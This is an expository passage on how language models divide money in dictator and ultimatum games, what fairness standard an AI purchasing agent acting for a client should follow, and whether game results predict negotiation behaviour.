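Ratings may also be a poor guide to how people treat a model's offers. Niszczota and Antoniou cite a 2025 experiment by Borthakur and colleagues in which people rejected an AI's low offers more often than a person's, and its high offers less often. Both results differ from the ratings. However, the games were repeated, and people may reject offers to influence later ones. A 2003 study by Sanfey and colleagues found that people reacted more negatively to low offers from people than from computers. This evidence doesn't settle which standard a model should follow when it makes a low offer.

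### What a client wants from an agent

In these experiments, people rated models that acted for someone else. They might want a model that acted for them to behave differently. Niszczota and Antoniou mention a similar conflict over self-driving cars, where people agree that a car should sacrifice its driver to save more lives but would not want to own one that did.

Suppose Grace asks a model to buy her a printer. She would pay up to $1,000, and the seller would accept as little as $600. At $600, Grace would pay $400 less than her maximum, a gain that economists call her surplus. The model offers $800, which gives half of that $400 to the seller. In an ultimatum game, this would be an even split, the most common human offer. Whether Grace's agent should make this offer depends on what the agent is supposed to do.

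If models should match human fairness, a model that divides money as people do has done well. The best argument for this standard is that when a model bargains for a buyer, the seller's interests matter too. When two people bargain, each may hold back out of concern for the other, and that restraint would disappear if both used agents that took everything they could. An agent that makes offers people recognise as fair may also have fewer of them rejected.

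But the ultimatum game may be the wrong source for the human standard. Much of the fall in offers that Hoffman and colleagues observed came from describing the game as a sale, and few people buying a printer feel obliged to work out the seller's lowest price and split the difference. The standard also varies widely between societies. And the model is giving away Grace's money, not its own as a dictator does when she shares $10. Even if people in Grace's position would often give up $200, that doesn't mean Grace has agreed to.

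Another view is that the model should serve the interests of its principal, the person it acts for, within accepted norms. For instance, it should try to get Grace a good price without lying to the seller. This view reflects her reason for delegating the task. The ratings in the second experiment give it some support, because people objected less to rejecting an offer when a model had been too generous with its principal's money.

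An agent of this kind, like a selfish proposer in the ultimatum game, might still make a generous offer to avoid rejection. If it expected the seller to reject anything below $800, it should offer $800, which would look exactly like a preference for equality.

It is hard to decide which norms count. In the first experiment, participants judged low offers less appropriate from a model than from a person, which suggests that a model should be more generous than its principal would be. The agent also needs information about Grace's interests. She may buy from this seller every month and want to keep a good relationship, or she may care about the seller's income. In either case, an agent that considered only the price would serve her badly.

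One could also argue that a model should have no preference about who gets what and should follow instructions instead. Grace would decide how generous to be with her own money and would remain responsible for the result. Her neighbour could tell the same model to split every gain equally. A developer whose model acts for millions of people would not have to impose one idea of fairness on all of them.

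However, Grace's instruction to buy a printer did not mention the split. The model has to offer some price, and any default will favour one side. When people asked for "an allocation" without naming a goal, the models in Hosseini and Khanna's study maximised the total, which is a distributive choice even if nobody asked for it. Han and colleagues found that the standard of fairness in a model's written reasoning depended on the question. When asked whether a share was acceptable, the model mostly wrote about whether it was fair, but when asked whether to swap, it usually wrote only about its own gain.

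Models may also fail to follow instructions about sharing. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* assigned some ultimatum proposers a selfless attitude, which should have led them to keep no more than 30 per cent of the money. Four models released between mid-2025 and 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8, did not consistently stay within that limit, though the test had only ten games per condition. When Hosseini and Khanna told GPT-4o that it cared about equality, it proposed a perfectly equal outcome only about 17 per cent of the time, and the other models did so even less often. Some of these failures may come from poor calculation, but Grace would be worse off either way.

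In this example, an even split is hard to defend unless Grace asked for it, the seller would probably have rejected a smaller share, or an accepted norm required it. The case for matching human fairness is stronger when a model has no client, as when it divides relief supplies among several families. But even then, copying people exactly could mean giving each person 45 when everyone could have had more.

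An agent can also harm its client by being too strict. Han and colleagues warn that a model that insists on a high standard of fairness may reject shares that the people it represents would accept. If Grace were selling the printer and would be happy with $700, an agent that refused anything below an even split could lose her the sale.

### Whether the games predict conduct in other tasks

Before letting a model buy printers, a firm might test it in the dictator or ultimatum game. The test is useful only if the model's behaviour in the game predicts how it will negotiate the purchase. We found no study that measured a language model's inequality aversion and then checked whether it predicted how the model negotiated. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), a paper on bargaining between models, raises the broader question of what a model's behaviour in an economic game shows.

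The closest test we found uses other games instead of negotiations. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) tested Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8, each with about 30 billion parameters. The models first completed 15 choice tasks of the kind economists use to measure preferences, including Kerschbamer's equality equivalence test. They then played three games with a scripted partner for up to five rounds. In one, players could contribute to a common good. In another, they risked a loss if together they contributed too little. In the third, they drew on a shared resource that could run out.

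Abels and colleagues described the models' preferences with a utility function that, apart from a fixed scale, is

*U* = *m*[(1 − *a*)*X* + *aY*] − *q*|*X* − *Y*| + *eE*

Here *X* is the model's own money, *Y* is the partner's and *E* is the effect on the environment. The weights *m*, *q* and *e* apply to money, inequality and the environment, and *a* is the share of *m* that goes to the partner's money. Because *q* is the same whether the model is ahead or behind, it can't separate α from β.

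A model might contribute little because it puts a low weight on the partner's money, or because it ignores later rounds. Abels and colleagues therefore estimated preferences together with decision habits, such as how much weight a model gave to future rounds, how often it repeated its last choice and how often it chose at random. They also gave the models 24 personas with different priorities to create a wide range of behaviour to predict.

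Preferences estimated from the 15 choice tasks did not consistently predict behaviour in the three games. A description fitted to one game was a better predictor, and kept some of its predictive value in the other two. This suggests that the models' behaviour is somewhat consistent across similar tasks, but that standard tests of social preferences may not detect it. The fitted descriptions include decision habits as well as preferences, so their success in a new game does not by itself show that the preferences are stable.

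The result is a reason for caution about using a dictator game to choose a purchasing agent, although negotiation could be easier or harder to predict than these games. The prompts specified the rule the model's partner would follow, whereas a buyer usually has to guess what the seller will accept.

Some evidence suggests that models behave consistently within a single kind of game. In the centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to take the larger share of a growing pot or pass and let it grow. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) found that behaviour in two versions of this game depended more on which model was playing than on the version or the type of prompt. This is encouraging for comparisons between models, but the two versions are much more similar to each other than either is to a purchase.

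Training can make a model's pricing depend less on the prompt. Lu and colleagues gave their models pricing prompts that encouraged either competition or collusion. The difference in prices between the two kinds of prompt was largest for ordinary GPT-4o and smallest for the version trained on moral preferences. However, the researchers trained these preferences deliberately, so the result does not show that an ordinary model's choices in the games predict its prices.

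A model's role may affect its choices as much as the task does. Llama 3.3 offered far less when it advised a human than when it played for itself against another AI, and a firm that saw only how it played for itself would expect it to give away nearly all of a client's surplus. A direct test should therefore measure how the model divides money on behalf of a client, then have it make purchases in which the researchers know both sides' price limits. With several models, researchers could check whether those that gave away more of a client's money in the game also paid higher prices. They should also check whether the game predicted prices better than one trial purchase did, since a firm could easily run the trial instead.
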